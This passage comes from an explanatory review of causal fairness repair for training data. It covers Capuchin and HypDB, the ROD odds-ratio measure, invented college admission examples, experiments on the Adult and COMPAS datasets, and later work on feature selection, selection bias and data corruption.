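| Original | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 80% and 20% | 20% |
| Fewest rows changed | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 6% |
| Matrix factorization | 2.2 | 7.8 | 17.7 | 63.5 | 22% | 11% |
| Independent coupling | 6.4 | 13.6 | 25.6 | 54.4 | 32% | 20% |

All three repairs remove the gap, but they result in different numbers of people admitted to the department. The repair that changes the fewest rows deletes 15 of the 16 admitted men, so it removes discrimination against women without admitting any more of them. It also leaves far fewer men in the data, which violates the condition on test data. Independent coupling always meets that condition because it changes only how the label relates to the other columns.

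Salimi later co-wrote *OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a learning algorithm depends on the distribution as a whole and that counting changed rows measures changes to it poorly. The system edits values inside rows instead of inserting and deleting whole rows. The user sets a penalty for turning one row into another, and the system uses a branch of mathematics called optimal transport to find the edits that produce independence with the smallest total penalty. It outputs probabilities for changing each kind of row, which the user can also apply to new data.

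Another criticism is that a repair can distort relationships that the constraint doesn't mention. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, imagine an employer that prefers men for manual work regardless of strength. A repair can make hiring independent of gender among equally strong applicants by making every man in the data strong and every woman weak. This satisfies the constraint, but the data no longer describe a real workforce. Independent coupling can't cause this problem because it preserves the relationship between gender and strength, but methods that look for a small change by some other measure risk causing it.

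### Repairing a college that was already fair

College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and it is justifiably fair when department is admissible. Suppose its records contain only gender, department and admission. Repairing them by independent coupling gives men and women the same admission rate within each department. Department A admitted 50 of its 60 applicants, so the repaired rate there is 83% for both genders, or 8.3 of the 10 men and 41.7 of the 50 women. Department B admitted 50 of its 140 applicants, so the repaired rate is 36%, or 32.1 of the 90 men and 17.9 of the 50 women. Across the college, the original records show a 50% admission rate for both genders, but the repaired records show 40.5% for men and 59.5% for women.

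The repaired data satisfy the paper's condition, and a model trained on them would be justifiably fair, because the new gap between men and women arises entirely from choice of department. But the original process was also justifiably fair, and it treated equally qualified people equally. The repair created the gap and made admission depend less on merit.

This can happen because the condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary, as Salimi and colleagues say in the Bulletin article. The condition fails here because gender predicts admission within each department, whatever the reason. Another repair method wouldn't help, because a college with a biased lottery could produce exactly the same data in these three columns.

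If the college records qualifications and the user labels them admissible, the data needs no repair. If the user leaves them inadmissible, the repair must make admission independent of qualifications within each department, and 83% of the unqualified applicants to department A would get in. Yet the college is justifiably fair under either label, because gender doesn't affect qualifications in this example.

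Later work offers partial remedies. *CausalPre*, by Zheng and colleagues, puts attributes unrelated to the protected attribute in a separate category and lets them influence the label freely. Qualifications in College II could go in that category. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) adds a hidden variable to the model of the fair world to represent factors that nobody recorded. In one example, a scholarship program treats test scores as inadmissible because family wealth affects them. A high score from a poor student may be evidence of resilience, which predicts academic success, but an ordinary repair discards that evidence along with the rest of the score. The method assumes that the hidden factor is independent of the protected attribute and estimates it from its traces in inadmissible columns. It would not work on the three-column version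 of College II, which has no inadmissible column.

### Leaving columns out instead

A much simpler way to get a justifiably fair model is to train it only on the admissible attributes. Its predictions then depend only on those attributes, so holding them fixed also fixes the prediction. This works for any model, regardless of its accuracy.

Dropping the forbidden columns also gives the same result as independent coupling in the ideal case. After that repair, the rate for each label depends only on the admissible attributes and equals the rate in the original data for the same attributes. A model that learns the repaired table perfectly therefore makes the same predictions as one that learns the original table without the forbidden columns. Salimi and colleagues report better accuracy from repaired data, but they attribute the gain to enforcing independence only approximately, so the model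 can still use some of the information it was supposed to ignore. Their other, sounder reason for repair is that an organization that has to publish all the columns can't drop any.

Dropping every column that isn't admissible can waste harmless information. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, look for columns that are safe to keep. The user names the protected and admissible attributes, and their algorithm, SeqSel, sorts the rest with two rounds of independence tests:

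1. It keeps a column if it is independent of the protected attribute, either outright or given some of the admissible attributes.
2. From the remaining columns, it keeps any that tell us nothing more about the label once we know the admissible attributes and the columns kept in the first round. Such a column may reveal gender, but an ideal model has no reason to use it.

Given College II's full records, SeqSel would keep qualifications in the first round, without anyone having to label them admissible, because half of each gender is qualified. A model could then learn the college's actual rule. A repair that treated qualifications as inadmissible would have erased that rule from the data.

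Running many tests produces false alarms, so a faster version, GrpSel, tests columns in batches and splits a batch only if it fails. On a German credit dataset, this cut the number of tests from 525 to 81. Both versions assume faithfulness, and the second round also assumes a model that predicts as well as the data allow. They can miss safe columns that only an intervention would reveal. But they leave the remaining data unchanged, which helps when circumstances change. When Galhotra and colleagues altered how strongly the protected attribute affected the label in their test data, the gap in error rates between groups stayed at zero with the selected columns but grew by up to 15% with earlier methods that modify training data.

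### Bias from other steps in preparing data

Repairing the training data is only one part of the program that Salimi and colleagues set out in 2019. The repair method handles only one constraint, which must cover every column. Data with several labels or protected attributes may need several constraints, and these can conflict.

Filters are a problem because variables that are independent in a whole table may not be independent in part of it. Across College II, gender and admission are independent. But if an analyst building a model for department A keeps only its 60 applicants, the admission rate in the remaining data is 100% for men and 80% for women. The proposed software would rewrite such a filter as little as possible so that the selected rows still satisfy the fairness constraint. The same software would repair the raw data if it were applied to a filter that selects every row.

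Salimi and colleagues also want to examine where labels come from. Labeling by hand is expensive, so engineers often use *weak supervision*, in which rules of thumb, crowd workers or existing databases supply rough labels. Systems such as Snorkel estimate each source's reliability from its disagreements with the others, then give more weight to labels from the more reliable sources. If most of the sources share a bias, the system can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The researchers call for methods that detect biased sources and combine labels fairly.

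The last proposal concerns *provenance*, the record of where data came from and what happened to them. Existing tools can use it to explain why a table breaks an ordinary constraint, for example because two customers have the same account number. A fairness constraint depends on how often values occur across the table, so no single row breaks it. An explanation would have to identify the sources or groups of rows that contribute most to the violation. This is close to a question Salimi studied as a doctoral student, about what causes a query's answers.

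## What do the experiments and later work show?

Most of the evidence on HypDB and Capuchin comes from Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people taken from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Researchers usually use it to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, a study of the dataset's origins and faults, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it.

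### The income gap in Adult

In the Adult dataset, 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, a gap that several earlier papers had reported as gender discrimination. Salimi and colleagues used HypDB to adjust this comparison and estimate two effects of gender on income. The *total effect* covers every causal path from gender to income, while the *direct effect* excludes paths through other recorded variables, such as education. The adjusted rates were 23% for women and 25% for men for the total effect, and about 10% and 11% for the direct effect. HypDB also scores variables by their responsibility for the bias in the original query. Marital status scored 0.58, education 0.13, and no other variable more than 0.07.

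HypDB's two-point estimate of the total effect can't be right as a causal estimate. Nothing else in the table causes a person's gender, so the total effect of gender should equal the observed gap of 19 points. HypDB adjusts for whatever its algorithm identifies as causes of gender, so it must have treated some correlates of gender as causes. Salimi and his coauthors do concede that the Adult data fails the assumptions needed for causal conclusions.

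The responsibility scores were more useful, because Salimi and colleagues used them to find a problem in the data. The Adult dataset contains many more married men than married women, and the married people in it are much more likely to have high incomes. Salimi and colleagues say the income field holds adjusted gross income from tax forms, which could be household income when a couple files jointly.

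The Adult dataset's documentation supports the HypDB and Capuchin papers on where the income field came from. The UCI repository, which hosts Adult, lists a minimum adjusted gross income among the conditions for including a row. According to its notes on a related census dataset, Adult's label came from adjusted gross income, not total personal income. Ding and colleagues, who matched Adult to the original survey records, nevertheless describe the label as an individual's income, which is doubtful for couples who file jointly. Adult also has more than eight husbands for every wife. That would make sense if the survey recorded a couple's joint income on one spouse's row and the income condition then removed the other spouse, but this is an inference. The HypDB paper's wording, that the field "could be household income", is safer than the Capuchin paper's unqualified claim that it reports household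 income for married people.

Salimi and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the Adult dataset "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination", but a year later it was the main test of Capuchin. Adult can reasonably be used to test whether a repair removes a statistical dependence, but we learn little about discrimination in pay from a successful repair.

HypDB did better on simulated data with a known answer. In that data, lung cancer causes fatigue, which leads to car accidents, but cancer has no direct effect on them. The raw accident rates were 60% without cancer and 77% with it. HypDB's direct-effect estimates were 18.9% and 18.5%, which correctly indicate almost no direct effect.

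Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* had found that the retailer Staples had higher online prices for people with lower incomes. HypDB found no direct effect of income on price. Staples charged more to customers who lived far from competitors' stores, and people with low incomes tended to live farther away. This explains the disparity, but someone still has to decide whether distance is an admissible reason for a higher price.

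### Measuring discrimination with an odds ratio

To evaluate Capuchin without a causal graph, Salimi and colleagues introduced the *ratio of observational discrimination* (ROD). It compares the odds of a positive outcome for the privileged and protected groups, among people whose admissible attributes have the same values $a$:

$$\delta(a) = \frac{\Pr(O=1 \mid S=0, a)\,/\,\Pr(O=0 \mid S=0, a)}{\Pr(O=1 \mid S=1, a)\,/\,\Pr(O=0 \mid S=1, a)}$$

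A value of 1 means no evidence of discrimination, and a value above 1 suggests discrimination against the protected group. (Strictly, the formula uses only those admissible attributes that belong to the outcome's Markov boundary.)

ROD is computed by counting rows, so it is an associational measure. It expresses conditional statistical parity as a ratio of odds and has the same weakness. In College II, the invented college that admits every qualified applicant, department B admits 40 men and rejects 50, and admits 10 women and rejects 40. With department as the only admissible attribute, ROD is 0.8 divided by 0.25, or 3.2. ROD therefore indicates substantial discrimination in a college that is fair under the paper's own definition. Making qualifications admissible would remove the gap.

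In their experiments, Salimi and colleagues pooled the ratios from different groups using standard methods for odds ratios, which can also hide discrimination. In College I, which admits people by hobby, ROD is 16 in department A and 1/16 in department B. These methods give a pooled ROD of exactly 1, which means no discrimination. The team invented College I to show that demographic parity can miss biases that cancel out, but their own summary measure misses them too. A low pooled ROD in the experiments could therefore mean that discrimination was absent or that it ran in opposite directions in different groups.

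### Capuchin's own tests

The main experiments used about 48,000 records from Adult and 7,000 from COMPAS. Salimi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. They repaired only the training data.

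On Adult, Salimi and his coauthors treated marital status as inadmissible and attributes such as age, education, occupation and working hours as admissible. Every repair method reduced ROD for every classifier. In most cases the remaining bias was not statistically significant, and it generally favored women. In the best-known result, "soft" MaxSAT, which enforces only a fraction of the constraints, removed almost half the measured bias while lowering accuracy by only one percentage point.

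This is a good trade, but the loss may be unusually small on Adult. Ding and colleagues found that Adult's $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 and at the 89th percentile among women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. They rebuilt the dataset with other thresholds and tested three earlier fairness methods. With a threshold near $25,000, those methods lost significantly more accuracy in reaching demographic parity than they did near $50,000. They didn't test Capuchin, but its one-point loss was also measured at the $50,000 threshold.

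On COMPAS, Salimi and his coauthors treated prior convictions, severity of the charge and age as admissible, so the repair only had to remove the direct influence of race. All methods again reduced ROD, and in some cases accuracy rose because the repair prevented overfitting. Matrix factorization and independent coupling outperformed MaxSAT, the reverse of the result on Adult. The researchers attribute this to the number and size of the groups of matching people in each dataset. Adult has many admissible attributes, which divide the data into many small groups. COMPAS has fewer and larger groups, which produce far more constraints for the MaxSAT solver.

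They also compared Capuchin with two earlier methods that modify data to achieve demographic parity. Feldman and colleagues' method changes each attribute until its distribution is the same in both groups. Calmon and colleagues' method randomly alters attributes and labels while limiting how much any one person's record can change. On a simplified version of Adult, all methods reduced ROD, and Capuchin's repairs preserved more accuracy. On simplified COMPAS data, both earlier methods improved demographic parity but increased ROD, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Every Capuchin method was more accurate than Calmon's, and all except MaxSAT were more accurate than Feldman's.

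The increase in ROD supports the authors' warning that equalizing overall rates can create gaps between people with similar records. However, the comparison between methods gives Capuchin an advantage, because both rivals are designed to transform test data as well as training data, and here they transformed only the training data. The simplified COMPAS data also had no statistically significant ROD initially, so Capuchin had little to repair.

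### The COMPAS scores

Salimi and colleagues also used ROD to examine the COMPAS scores themselves. The 95% confidence interval was 0.7 to 0.9 for actual recidivism and 0.3 to 0.5 for a high COMPAS score. Both outcomes are undesirable, and values below 1 mean that Black defendants had higher odds of them than white defendants with similar records. The researchers conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds of recidivism by a factor close to 2 and that its scores are "highly racially biased".

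This doesn't follow from the intervals. Suppose that everyone in a group with matching records has either a 40% or a 60% risk of reoffending, because of something not in the data, and that a score correctly labels the 60% people high-risk. Suppose also that 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants are in the riskier category. Then 52% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants reoffend:

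| | Black defendants | White defendants | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 52% | 48% | 0.85 |
| Rated high-risk | 60% | 40% | 0.44 |

Both ratios fall inside the paper's intervals, yet the score has not overestimated anyone's risk. The gap widens because a cutoff turns a modest difference in probability into a yes-or-no label. COMPAS could still be discriminatory, for example if the unrecorded factor is one that courts shouldn't use. But we can't use the intervals to tell whether that is the case or the score is accurate and the gap comes from the cutoff.

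### A comparison with other methods

Salimi also co-wrote the broadest test of the method, *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), which compared 18 versions of 13 fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. The researchers included Capuchin's full MaxSAT repair and matrix factorization. They left out soft MaxSAT because they had no instructions for choosing how much to repair, so the comparison doesn't test the one-point result.

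The table gives their cross-validated averages, with ordinary logistic regression as the baseline. A fairness score of 1 is perfect. The parity score is the lower of the two groups' positive-prediction rates divided by the higher, and each effect score is 1 minus the size of the estimated causal effect.

| | Accuracy | Parity score | Total effect score | Direct effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
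| Adult, no repair | 84% | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Adult, MaxSAT | 81% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Adult, matrix factorization | 78% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, no repair | 68% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| COMPAS, MaxSAT | 62% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| COMPAS, matrix factorization | 62% | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| German credit, no repair | 77% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| German credit, MaxSAT | 68% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
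| German credit, matrix factorization | 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The repairs improved nearly every fairness score but lowered accuracy by three to nine points. In the German data, 70% of applicants are low-risk, so a model that labeled everyone low-risk would be as accurate as either repair.

Some methods that change the learning algorithm did better on all four of these measures. On Adult, a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the loss of accuracy reached 82%, with scores of 0.74, 0.98 and 0.99. On COMPAS, a method by Agarwal and colleagues reached 66%, with scores of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.99. Neither method uses a causal definition of fairness, so their results count against the claim that fairness should be handled in the data. However, the comparison doesn't measure exactly what Capuchin aims for. Justifiable fairness permits gender to affect income through education, for instance,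 but the total effect score penalizes that. Islam and colleagues didn't report ROD.

Other tests by Islam and colleagues also complicate the case for pre-processing. A repaired dataset should work with any learning algorithm, but when they paired pre-processing methods with five kinds of classifier, the balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably. They recommend tuning each classifier to the repaired data. They also added errors to the COMPAS training data for half of the Black defendants and a tenth of everyone else. Most methods that modify data or algorithms lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Post-processing was more robust, but on clean data it was typically 2 to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness goal.

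Speed is a smaller concern at this scale. In the Capuchin paper, repairing the Adult dataset took 12 seconds with independent coupling, 20 with matrix factorization and 40 with full MaxSAT. Islam and colleagues found causal methods, including both of Capuchin's repairs, significantly slower than simpler pre-processing. Unusually, MaxSAT got faster as they added attributes, because smaller groups of matching people produce fewer constraints.

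### Unrepresentative and faulty data

Capuchin's guarantee depends on new people resembling those in the repaired data. Cross-validation can't test this properly, because the training and test rows come from the same table. Ding and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state, tested them on data from another, and found that accuracy and fairness could rise or fall. In the Capuchin paper, Salimi and colleagues had already named unrepresentative training data as a problem for future work.

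Salimi's *Publications* list includes several later papers on selection bias. In *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2023), Zhu, Galhotra, Sabri and Salimi consider an analyst who knows something about how a sample was selected but can't observe the whole population. To reflect this uncertainty, they calculate the range of values a fairness measure could take in that population instead of a single score, then train models that remain fair across the range. This method suits a dataset like Adult, where an inclusion rule may have removed most of the wives.

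Other papers, including the one on OTClean, deal with errors in the data. Zhu and Salimi made a broader case for correcting biased data in *Overcoming Data Biases* (2024). *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), by Zhu, Salimi and three colleagues, describes a search for the realistic error patterns that damage a model most. Errors in real data are rarely random. For example, a clinic that serves mainly poor patients may keep worse records, and a test with random errors would miss the resulting harm.

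SubCure (2026) looks for small sets of rows whose removal would move a causal estimate into a range the user chooses. If deleting a few rows can make an estimated effect disappear, the original estimate was weak evidence of discrimination, and a repair that deletes rows can improve a fairness score without changing the data much overall.

### Work by other groups

Deleting rows can also change each group's share of the data. In *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (2025), Liu and colleagues study repairs that delete rows to satisfy ordinary database rules. If one group's records contain more errors, the smallest repair removes more of that group. They ask how many extra rows a repair must delete to keep each group's share at a required level. Their rules aren't fairness constraints, but Capuchin's approach carries the same risk. The smallest repair of department A in College I,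 for example, deleted most of the men.

Other researchers have used Capuchin's repair as a measuring device. In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) consider databases that analysts can't inspect directly. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. The authors propose three unfairness scores that still work with this noise:

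- how strongly the protected attribute and the outcome depend on each other;
- roughly how many rows one would have to insert or delete to make them independent, which they estimate with a version of Capuchin's MaxSAT method;
- how much the most influential rows contribute to the dependence.

The researchers tested the scores on 10,000 rows of the Adult dataset. They checked whether income was independent of education, of sex, of race, and of sex among people who work the same hours. All three scores followed a similar pattern across the four tests, and this pattern matched the gaps in predictions from two models trained privately on the same rows. An organization could therefore get a warning about a dataset before training a model on it. But the scores measure dependence, so a user still has to decide which dependences are unfair. The researchers included education, for example, because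 they expected income to depend on it.

All of these evaluations used benchmark or simulated data, and none followed an organization that used Capuchin to make real decisions. Islam and colleagues could download Feldman's and Calmon's methods from AI Fairness 360, an open-source library, but Capuchin had no public repository, so they had to get its code from its authors by email.
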